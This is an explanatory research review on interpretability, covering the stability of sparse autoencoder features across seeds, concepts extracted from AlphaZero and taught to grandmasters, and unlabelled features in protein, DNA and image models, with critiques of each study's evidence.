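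Longer training helped up to a point. With 64 active features, among the features that matched in both other runs or in neither, the share that matched in both rose from 15 per cent after 50 million tokens to 76 per cent after a billion. With 256 active features, that share stayed near zero throughout. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens in GPT-2, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent, so more training is unlikely to eliminate unstable features.

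The type of SAE matters as well. These are some of the results from GPT-2:

| Type of SAE | Features active at a time | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The older type of SAE, which uses a sparsity penalty, was the most stable across seeds, but it reconstructed activations less accurately than a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. Researchers therefore can't choose a method by stability alone.

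### Whether matched features have matching effects

Two features can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs, and removing each one would then have a different effect on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) directly compared these effects in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into lists of numbers.

Li removed one feature from a layer and recorded the change in the model's output, δ. Li then restored the feature, removed its match from an SAE trained with another seed, and recorded that change, δ′. The error is

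Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, a match that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much just passes.

Twelve per cent of pairs passed in a middle layer of DINOv2, 41 per cent in a late layer of SigLIP, and 70 per cent in a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller SAE. The middle layer's SAEs were the least sparse, with about 552 features active at a time, compared with 76 in the setting where 70 per cent passed. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches. These are weak controls, but they show that the test doesn't pass arbitrary pairs.

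The usual threshold of 0.7 was too lenient. In the middle layer, 512 pairs had cosines above 0.7 for both the features' directions and their activating patterns, but 208 of these still failed. Li predicted the results much better by requiring a cosine of at least 0.96 for the directions and 0.71 for the activating patterns. This rule was wrong for at most 3.4 per cent of pairs. The 0.96 threshold is close to the 0.95 at which psychologists treat two factors as equal.

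If a feature in one SAE were a rotated version of several features in another, a weighted sum of those features should have the same effect. Li fitted such sums using every feature in the second SAE, but at most 11 of the 2,048 poorly matched pairs in the middle layer passed. Unlike in a rotated factor model, the set of active features in an SAE depends on the input, so two SAEs may cover the same region without either being able to reproduce the other's features.

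The test is useful for the harder cases because it works on features without names. Li also wanted to know whether features that passed kept the same label in the other SAE, but too few of them had labels to tell. It is uncertain how far the percentages apply to language models. Lim and colleagues showed that matched language features are active on the same tokens, but they note that this doesn't establish that the features have the same effects.

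### Stability from the training method

Researchers can make features more stable by restricting what an SAE can learn. Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced for image models in 2025, tie each feature to representative points calculated from the training data. Brzozowski and Chung have since disputed what the stability of these SAEs means. According to Li, they attribute it to how the SAEs are initialised and to the metric used to measure stability.

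If every run began from the same points in the data, the finished SAEs would agree even if they had learned little in training. Korznikov and colleagues observed that feature directions in ordinary SAEs tend to stay near where they began, while the reconstruction error falls quickly. The metric can also make two SAEs look more alike than they are, for instance when many nearly identical features in one SAE all match a single feature in the other.

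The dispute matters less for language models so far, because Gerasimov and colleagues could not get archetypal SAEs to reconstruct text activations well enough to include them in their comparison. But their own test and Lim's have a milder form of the same weakness, because every run used the same data in the same order. The results therefore don't show whether training on the data in a different order would produce the same features.

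In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) made sparse autoencoders more stable by penalising large weights. They counted features as shared only if both their directions and the patterns that activated them matched across three seeds. In Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the proportion of working features that were shared from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent.

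Most of the features died in the process. With 40 active at a time, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived. The number of shared features therefore rose far less than the percentage did, from about 330 (2 per cent of the full set) to about 600 (35 per cent of the survivors). The survivors were somewhat more useful, however. Among features with a valid explanation, adding a feature successfully steered the model's text 13 per cent of the time, up from 6 per cent.

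Without the penalty, fewer than 10 per cent of the features in this study had matching directions across seeds. Lim and colleagues found 64 per cent in the same language model, using smaller SAEs trained differently. A stability figure therefore applies to a particular combination of model and training method.

### Larger autoencoders and different data

Changing the seed is a fairly weak test. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) instead changed the size of the SAE and the data. They assume that a model's activations are sums of a few features drawn from a long list, and prove that if the inputs combine these features in enough different ways, the list is unique among efficient descriptions. Larger SAEs should then recover more of the list, starting with the most common features.

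They tested this on two models that turn passages of text into lists of numbers. About 70 per cent of the features in 4,096-feature SAEs had a match, again at a cosine of 0.7, in each of five larger SAEs with up to 131,072 features. Common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. Principal components from the same collections shared at most 15 per cent, and usually about 1 per cent, so similarity between the collections can't easily explain the SAEs' overlap.

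Finding a feature again in an SAE of a different size, or in one trained on different text, is better evidence than agreement between seeds that the feature doesn't depend on one SAE size or dataset. But in every version of the test, common features are more likely to be found again than rare ones. A smaller SAE might miss a rare feature because it has too few features, and an SAE trained on other text might miss it because that text has too few examples.

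The uniqueness proof also requires that no combination of up to 2K features can come close to cancelling out, where K is the largest number of features that any input uses. This excludes the case that gave Gerasimov and colleagues trouble, twenty features in one plane, because any three of them can be combined to cancel out. The theory of Peng and colleagues therefore allows for a model in which most features are unique and some are not, but it doesn't show which kind a given unnamed feature is.

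## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, is a better place than a language model to look for ideas nobody has had, because it learned entirely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Researchers can also compare concepts from AlphaZero with centuries of written chess theory, and use puzzles to test whether someone has learned one.

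McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

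### Finding a concept by comparing lines of play

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these to explore continuations and choose the line of play it rates best. Schut and colleagues kept this line and some inferior lines from the same search. They reasoned that if the best line carries out a plan, some quantity in the network's activations should be higher along it than along the others.

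Let z_t⁺ be the activations at one layer after t moves of the best line, and z_t⁻ the activations after t moves of an inferior line. The method looks for the vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ for every t up to T

where T is the length of the line. As in a sparse autoencoder, minimising the sum of absolute values ‖v‖₁ favours a vector with few non-zero entries. Here is a made-up example in which the activations are lists of only three numbers:

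| | Best line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | 3, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, −1 |
| After move 2 | 4, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, −1, 1 |

Only the first number is higher on the best line both times. If we require a gap of at least 1, the solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the other two numbers zero weight. The method needs some minimum gap because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy the inequality.

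The researchers reverse the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They leave out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also add worse lines that branch off later in the best line, which narrows the possible vectors.

Finding a vector that satisfies the inequalities is weak evidence of a concept. The two layers Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 numbers each, far more than the number of inequalities a line of play supplies. With so many numbers to weight, some vector would almost always satisfy the inequalities, even with the best and inferior lines swapped. Schut and colleagues accept that many of their vectors represent known concepts or apply to only one position.

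The researchers first checked the method on concepts that people already have. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, lists these as the presence of certain pieces, concepts built into the engine Stockfish (such as open files), themes from a collection of strategic puzzles, and openings. The method needed few labelled positions to find good vectors for these concepts. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also includes an amplification test, which strengthens a concept in the network's activations to see whether its play changes. This is useful because a vector can sort positions correctly and still have no influence on the network's moves.

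To find new concepts, the researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. They took positions from its games in which it and an earlier version, rated 75 Elo points lower, chose different moves as best. With that gap, the stronger version would score about 61 per cent against the weaker one.

### Teachability

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, so they required each one to be useful to another player. They tested this on a weaker network before they involved any people:

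1. Find other positions in which the same vector satisfies the inequalities. These are the concept's prototypes.
2. Choose a student, the latest earlier version of AlphaZero whose preferred move matches the final version's on fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes.
3. Train the student to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. Count how often the student and AlphaZero prefer the same move on the prototypes kept back from training.

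A weak player would learn something from almost any of a strong player's games, so the researchers also trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. Students improved much more on a concept's held-out prototypes after training on other prototypes of that concept than after training on random positions. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

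Teaching some of a concept's prototypes and testing on the rest is an out-of-sample test that doesn't require a name for the concept. If the prototypes had nothing in common, lessons on some of them should help with the rest no more than lessons on random positions do.

But students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than students taught with random positions did. The prototypes may therefore teach chess better in general, and some of the gain may not come from learning a particular concept. A stricter control would teach students one discovered concept and test them on another.

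The filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts, a figure Schut and colleagues link to the rule for choosing the student. Much of the removal may therefore reflect how well weaker networks already did on the prototypes rather than how much they learned from lessons.

### The novelty score

A useful concept could still be one that every grandmaster already knows. To judge novelty without a list of human concepts, the researchers compared AlphaZero's activations on its own games with its activations on grandmasters' games.

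Schut and colleagues began by counting the independent directions occupied by AlphaZero's games and by human games. In samples of 17,184 positions, AlphaZero's games occupied 8,269 directions at layer 19 and the human games 7,857. At layer 23 the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. In the raw description of the board, the human games had slightly more (730 against 728), so greater variety in AlphaZero's positions doesn't seem to explain the difference at the two layers. Schut and colleagues take that difference as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. But AlphaZero trained on its own games, so its network may simply be better at distinguishing the kinds of position that arise in them.

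The second step scores each vector. Let u_i^human and u_i^AZ be the main directions in the activations from the two sets of games. The novelty score is

min_β ‖v − Σ β_i u_i^human‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γ_i u_i^AZ‖²

where each sum runs over the first k directions. Each term is the error left after rebuilding v as well as possible from one set of games. If v has length 1, and the human directions leave 40 per cent of its squared length unexplained while AlphaZero's leave 30 per cent, the score is 0.1. A concept passes if the score is positive for every value of k that the researchers tried.

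The second filter removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teachability filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

The novelty score is weaker evidence of novelty than its name suggests. It requires no minimum difference, so a vector can pass even when human games reconstruct it almost as well as AlphaZero's games do. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably biases the comparison toward rating them as novel. Scoring well-known human concepts, using vectors found in the same games, would show how large this bias is. Human games may also leave out ideas that players know but rarely dare to try.

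### The four grandmasters

Lichess names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published results don't identify them. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts that the other players didn't. They first solved one set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's best lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each test had four puzzles per concept, and nobody told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

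| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 puzzles |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 puzzles |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 puzzles |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 puzzle |

The journal version gives the fourth grandmaster's result as 7 of 15, but the reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16. Either way, the fourth grandmaster solved one more puzzle than before. The first grandmaster accounts for nearly half of the total gain of 11 puzzles.

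Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Since a player can only gain or lose whole puzzles, the least spread-out results that fit these figures are five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three of zero and two losses of 1, which would give a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, for a p-value of about 0.02. The improvement probably wasn't all luck, but the evidence is far weaker than it would be with the reported standard error, which puts the average seven standard errors above zero and would practically rule out luck.

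The puzzles varied in difficulty, which adds noise. The researchers assigned them to the first or second test at random, so neither test was systematically easier. But each test had four puzzles per concept, so one unusually hard puzzle can change a score by 25 percentage points.

A more serious problem is that no grandmaster studied unrelated puzzles for comparison, although the researchers had used such a control for the student networks. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answers tended to be strange, quiet moves, and then looked harder for such moves in the second test. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level routinely look for unobvious ideas and are probably harder to influence in this way than weaker players. That is plausible, but the first grandmaster might also have improved from none to five by working out what kind of test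 it was.

Other chess studies show how to add the missing controls. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) taught people two basic tactics, forks and pins, with useful explanations, placebo explanations or none. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) balanced puzzle difficulty across conditions by dividing 30 puzzles into three groups and rotating them, so that each group appeared with no advice, with human advice and with advice from a language model. A repeat of the grandmaster study could give half the players lessons on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles and rotate the test puzzles in the same way.

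The scoring also depended entirely on AlphaZero, since a puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, so agreeing with it is usually a good sign. But a grandmaster could choose an equally good move and get no credit, or could learn to imitate AlphaZero's style without understanding the reason for a move. Evaluating the grandmasters' moves with a second engine could have shown whether they were as good as AlphaZero's.

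Solving more puzzles is also indirect evidence that someone has learned a concept. Under the definition of understanding in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, a more direct test would have been to ask the grandmasters to sort unfamiliar positions by concept. This would have shown whether they saw what the positions had in common.

Better-controlled evidence that people can learn strategies from machines comes from a different kind of task. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) compared chains of people in which each generation learned from the one before. In some chains, the first learners could copy machine players. In later generations of those chains, the odds of a machine-like move were about 2.4 times as high as in the all-human chains, and the difference lasted to the final generation.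 One person found the best strategy independently and also began to play more like the machines, so someone who plays like a machine may have found the same good strategy without copying it.

Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study. They also note that their method finds only concepts that a single direction in the activations can represent, and assumes one concept per plan. No direct replication seems to have appeared. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games, so outsiders can't repeat the search for concepts, but the puzzles are public and could be used in a new study of players. Poupart (2024) took a related approach in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, training sparse autoencoders on pairs of game trajectories and checking for spurious correlations.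 Poupart judged the features mainly by inspection and did not teach them to anyone.

### A new concept or a new use of old ones

Schut and colleagues describe in detail one concept from a puzzle where White has to develop a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first played it to g5 and retreated to e3 after Black attacked it by moving a pawn to h6. The bishop ended up on the same square, but the pawn move slightly weakened the shelter around Black's king.

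That small difference matters several moves later, when White trades the queen for a knight and a bishop, or 9 points for 6 by the usual count. White still comes out better if Black's pawn is on h6, but is losing if the pawn is on its original square.

In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moved the queen to d2. In one line that followed, White prepared to sacrifice a pawn right in front of its king. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful", because it also stopped a Black knight and protected a square, but called the pawn advance "not natural". This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Other comments from the grandmasters included "clever", "something new" and "very complicated".

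Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to gain long-term advantages, often by improving piece placement. Strong players already know each of these ideas, but the researchers say that combining them in these positions was new. This is the mildest of the three kinds of novelty described at the start of the report.

It is less clear that the two puzzles share one concept. Schut and colleagues concede that what they have in common may not be immediately obvious. They graphed how the vector relates to vectors for known concepts and found positive links to White's control of space and to recapturing pieces. These links fit the description, but they would also fit many other plans.

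The Lichess post argues that the grandmasters may not have lacked a concept. Players often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject it because they miss a critical move further on. In the bishop puzzle, provoking a pawn move is a familiar idea, and the hard part is seeing that the pawn on h6 makes a later queen sacrifice work. AlphaZero may have found the move because it calculates better.

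This is a good explanation of why the grandmasters missed such moves at first, but not of why they did better in the second test, because their ability to calculate can't have improved much during the study. They may have learned which ideas deserve a longer look. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar, that people have fixed habits about which concepts apply in which positions, while AlphaZero developed its own. A new sense of when to consider an old idea would be real chess knowledge, but it wouldn't be an alien concept.

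### Human concepts in the deeper layers of a chess transformer

If the strongest engines rely on unfamiliar concepts, human concepts might become harder to find in the layers closest to the choice of move. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model has 270 million parameters and 18 layers, and plays at grandmaster level without search.

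They looked for six human concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a pawn protects a knight. At layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 they trained three kinds of probe, one adapted from the AlphaZero method, to tell positions with a concept from positions without it. The adapted probe was right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time in the early layers for the clearer concepts. By layer 15, accuracy across the probes was typically 50 to 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

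Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations, but the results fit a more ordinary explanation equally well. Once a network has used control of the centre to choose a move, it may not keep that information where a probe can read it. Low accuracy in probing for six human concepts therefore doesn't show that unfamiliar concepts have replaced them.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces and so makes memorised openings useless. The abstract reports that accuracy fell by 10 to 20 per cent, but the detailed results show falls of between 1 and 12 percentage points. They took the fall as a sign that the model memorises patterns instead of understanding concepts. But in several cases, probes trained on Chess960 did no better on it than probes trained on ordinary chess.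 They acknowledge that the positions may simply be harder, and with 40 examples per concept, each figure is uncertain by several percentage points.

In some chess networks, human concepts don't fade in the deeper layers. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, notes that in AlphaZero the "bishop pair", the advantage of having both bishops, is clearest in the middle to late layers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that another chess network's preference for moves that served Stockfish's concepts was erratic across the early layers and followed steadier trends in the later ones.

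Litman's own experiments used Maia-3, an eight-layer model that imitates human players at a skill rating given as input. Litman removed the model's attention heads, which carry information between squares, one at a time and measured the effect on the model's score for a chosen move. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.88 of a layer as the rating rose from 700 to 2500. The model therefore relied more on deeper layers when imitating stronger players, even for a tactic that every club player can name. However, Maia-3 learned from human games, so its deeper layers are more likely than AlphaZero's to contain human concepts.

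## Features in protein, genome and physics models that match no known label

Biologists and physicists can look up many features, whereas chess has no complete catalogue of concepts. Protein databases record what experts know about particular stretches of a protein, and simulated physics data include the true answers. In most studies, researchers therefore extract features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), match them to the records, and then try to identify the unmatched ones.

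### Matching protein features to a database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting amino acids hidden from it. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs with 10,240 features on each of the six layers of ESM-2, a small protein model. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that experts review by hand. The concepts include binding sites, short recurring patterns called motifs, and domains, which are longer sections that often fold as a unit.

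They scored each pairing of a feature with a concept as follows:

precision = correct amino acids / all amino acids on which the feature is active

recall = domains where the feature is active on a correct amino acid / all domains with the concept

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall counts whole domains because features are often narrower than the database's concepts. One feature was active at only two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. It correctly identified all 45 of these proteins in the test set but covered only 1.1 per cent of their domains' amino acids, so counting by amino acid would give an F1 of about 0.02. Counting by domain raises both its recall and its F1 to 1.

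A feature counted as matching a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 both in the 25,000 proteins used to find the match and in another 25,000. Up to 2,548 features in a layer met this standard, compared with at most 46 of the model's own units. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds still tracked single types of amino acid. Database matching therefore distinguished a trained network from a random one, which automatic explanation scores had not done for language models.

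The threshold is lenient, however. A feature that is active in every correct domain still scores 0.5 if two thirds of its activations are on the wrong amino acids. Three features matched the beta barrels (rolled-up sheets) of one family of receptors, with scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first was specific to that family, while the other two responded to beta barrels in general, so their label was too narrow.

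Swiss-Prot concepts matched fewer than 20 per cent of the features across layers. Some of the unmatched features represent things biologists already know, such as the hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate. Other databases have gaps too. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading collection of short motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025. An unmatched feature may therefore be a known pattern missing from the database, a small part of a known pattern, noise, or something new.

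Simon and Zou also ran checks that don't require naming the feature. For each feature, they found the amino acid where it was most active and measured the feature's activity on amino acids within 6 ångströms of that one in the folded protein. They compared this with the same measurement after shuffling the activity values. A feature that is active on amino acids close together in the folded protein but far apart in the chain probably reflects something about the protein's shape.

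The researchers also tested three features that are active on every third amino acid in collagen-like regions, where glycine recurs at that interval. Strengthening one of these features at a single glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three places later. Features for glycine in general affected only the position that was changed. The researchers could have predicted this difference from the activation patterns without knowing about collagen.

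Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, studied a larger version of ESM-2. They classed a feature as specific to a protein family if its activity identified the family's members with an F1 above 0.7. To find important features that might not match any family, they trained a simple linear model to predict a property of each protein from its features, then inspected the features with the largest weights.

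For proteins that belong in the cell nucleus, the features with the largest weights matched known sequences that direct proteins there. But one feature that helped predict whether a protein belonged in a membrane activated mostly on runs of the amino acid alanine, and Adams and colleagues couldn't say why. They suggest biased training data, a fault in the SAE or the model, or an undiscovered mechanism. There may also be an ordinary explanation, since alanine is mildly water-repelling and readily forms helices, as many membrane-spanning segments do.

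In their results, the top early-layer feature for predicting disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, simply responded to the beginning of the chain, where many proteins are disordered. So a feature can predict a property well without having anything to do with its cause.

### Missing annotations

A feature sometimes appears to be wrong because the database is incomplete. One of Simon and Zou's features responds to a single amino acid in a motif called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and the remaining protein is listed with a Nudix motif in InterPro, a separate database. Another feature pointed to a missing label for a domain called peptidase S1, which other databases confirmed.

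Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, automated this search and found at least 491 missing labels for protein shapes. They also compared the local structures of the regions where each feature was active, and found that 615 of their 10,240 features were consistently active on similar structures in proteins without annotations. This comparison shows that a feature corresponds to something consistent in the proteins, even if the feature has no name.

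These confirmations are good evidence that the features generalise beyond the labelled examples. But the Nudix box and peptidase S1 were already known, and the features only showed where else they occur. The confirming evidence also came from databases, not new experiments.

Research on DNA models gives a better idea of how often an apparent error is a missing label. Evo 2 is a model trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs. In *Interpreting Evo 2*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes training SAEs on one of the model's layers and comparing the features with established biological concepts on a large scale. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* lists some of the results, including features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and for prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome.

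*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature worked cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best specialised tool scored about 0.79. The feature clearly contains information about prophages, but testing it on only a few well-chosen genomes would have made it look more reliable than it is.

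Lindsey and colleagues also reviewed 305 regions that were not labeled as prophages but that at least two of the DNA models they tested had flagged as such. They judged only 22 likely to be viral and another 92 possibly so. Many of the rest appeared to be other kinds of mobile DNA, which resemble prophages. The review covered several models' predictions, not this feature specifically, but it suggests that most apparent errors aren't due to missing labels. Some may occur because a model's category is broader than the human one.

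Readers learn little about unmatched features from a study that reports only its matches. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (Guan, He and Zhang, 2025) applies InterPLM's scoring to a small DNA model with 8,192 features. It describes features that match single DNA letters or known binding sites but does not explain the rest.

### When every feature gets a description

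If a database has no entry for a feature, researchers can ask a language model to describe it. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet information about proteins that activated a feature to different degrees. Claude wrote a description and then used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. For 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72. The descriptions predicted activity nearly as well for features that matched Swiss-Prot poorly.

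A high correlation does not show that a description is right in detail, because Claude predicted only the feature's highest activity in each protein, not where in the chain it occurred, and could see the protein's database entry. Claude could predict the activity well from a description such as "active in bacterial sugar-transferring enzymes" even if the feature responded to only one small part of those enzymes. The correlation was also below 0.72 for half the features.

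A protein SAE released in January 2026 has a description for every feature. Its developers used a system of GPT-5 agents to describe all 16,384 features of a model with 6 billion parameters, according to Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*. Hu and colleagues list 11 categories of description, such as ligand-binding sites and structural motifs, that cover all but 271 features. Even if all the remaining categories meant "unknown", less than 2 per cent of features would be unexplained, compared with more than 80 per cent in InterPLM.

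The newer model may well be easier to interpret, and GPT-5 can use knowledge that isn't in Swiss-Prot. But when a system describes every feature, readers can't tell which descriptions to doubt. If it would also have described noise, a description is no evidence that a feature is real. Researchers could test this by mixing in fake features, made from randomly chosen proteins, and counting how many the system left undescribed. If it described all 1,000 out of 1,000 fakes, its descriptions could still be useful as hypotheses, but it couldn't distinguish real features from noise.

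Hu and colleagues used the features to predict which of 161 kinds of reaction an enzyme catalyses. A simple classifier whose only input was which features were active was right 78.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.3 per cent for one based on short stretches of sequence and 80.5 per cent for BLASTp, a standard search for similar proteins. This is good evidence that the features contain biological information. The classifier didn't use the descriptions of the features, so its accuracy isn't evidence that those descriptions are correct.

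The descriptions of the most informative features fit textbook chemistry. The top feature for hydrolases, enzymes that use water to break bonds, supposedly responds to a well-known arrangement in their active site. But knowing whether this feature is active removes at most about 5 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme in the sample is a hydrolase. The fit with chemistry is also a weak test, because Hu and colleagues selected the top features from 16,384 and judged the fit by reading the descriptions.

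### Labels that make predictions

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, required each description to imply something that could turn out false. Boltz-1 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. They studied 141 of its less frequently active features in three stages:

1. A language model saw five stretches of protein and had to pick the one on which the feature was not active. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. A feature passed if the model was right at least half the time.
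2. The same language model, in a separate step, wrote a one-sentence description of the feature.
3. The researchers decided by hand which database category the description implied. Only then did they calculate whether the feature was unusually common in that category.

Seventeen features passed the first stage, but most may have passed because they each preferred a single amino acid. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted was slightly more accurate overall than the language model, and 16 of the 17 features also passed with this rule.

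The third stage dealt with this by testing the amino acid and its context separately. Suppose a feature is described as active on histidines and cysteines that bind zinc. In made-up numbers, 40 per cent of the places where it is active are zinc-binding sites, compared with 1 per cent of all amino acids and 5 per cent of histidines and cysteines. Comparing with all amino acids gives a 40-fold enrichment, but much of that comes from the feature's preference for histidine and cysteine. The fair comparison is with histidines and cysteines only, which gives an 8-fold enrichment.

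All 17 claims about amino acids held, which is unsurprising because the language model had seen the highlighted amino acids. Of the 16 testable claims about context, 11 held and 5 failed. A list of plausible descriptions would not have revealed these failures. They count against the descriptions but not necessarily the features, which might respond to different contexts.

The most striking success was a feature for a histidine in a three-letter motif of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. The feature was active on 9 of the 23 examples in the data and, in proteins that contained the motif, nowhere else.

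This feature and four zinc-binding features would all have failed a stability test with a cut-off of 0.5, because their directions had average cosine similarities of 0.21 to 0.41 with their best matches in SAEs trained from other seeds. Features that simply track an amino acid did better on the test than features that depend on context. A shared region of activation space didn't explain the instability, though five features are too few to be sure.

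This is a serious reason not to discard unstable features, but it may partly reflect these particular SAEs, which allow 256 features to be active at once on lists of only 384 numbers. Lim and colleagues found almost no stable features in a language model when their SAEs were similarly dense.

Jedryszek and Crook's method could expose a false label, but only by testing it against an existing category. If a feature responds to something that no database records, its description has to suggest a new measurement that could test it. Jedryszek and Crook also did not test whether Boltz-1 uses any of these features.

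### Withheld concepts

Another way to assess a method is to hide known concepts from it and see whether it finds them. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on an image model's activations without labels, then checked whether single features matched the labelled objects in ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes.

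An object counted as covered if the best feature for it had an average precision of at least 0.3, where 1 is perfect. The standard SAE covered 26 per cent of the objects, principal components and a related method each covered 8 per cent, and clustering covered 3 per cent. The SAE had an advantage over principal components analysis because it had 16,384 features rather than at most 1,024, but clustering also had 16,384 groups and did worst.

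Another type of SAE covered about 41 per cent of the objects but reconstructed the activations much less accurately. A researcher who chose an SAE by reconstruction error would have rejected the one that was better at finding objects.

They also tried the method on scientific images. It recovered parts of fish anatomy, and in *Heliconius* butterflies it helped find the markings that distinguish subspecies. For the butterflies, they ranked features by

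selectivity = 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the chance that a feature is more active on a random image of one subspecies than on a random image of the other. If p is 0.9, selectivity is 0.8. Markings that experts already use to identify the subspecies came near the top. This ranking needs labels for the subspecies but not for the markings, so it could also bring an unnamed marking to an expert's attention.

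Beattie and colleagues present this as preparation for discovery and leave finding unknown phenomena to future work. Unknown concepts may be harder to find than withheld ones. Chairs and fins have names because they are common and easy to see, but a pattern that biologists have overlooked for a century may be faint, spread over many measurements, or so rare that an SAE misses it too.

Rediscovery is also weak evidence about whether the unmatched features are real. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features and 200 of them match withheld concepts. The test would give the same result whether the other 800 were all noise or all discoveries, because it measures only how many known concepts the method finds.

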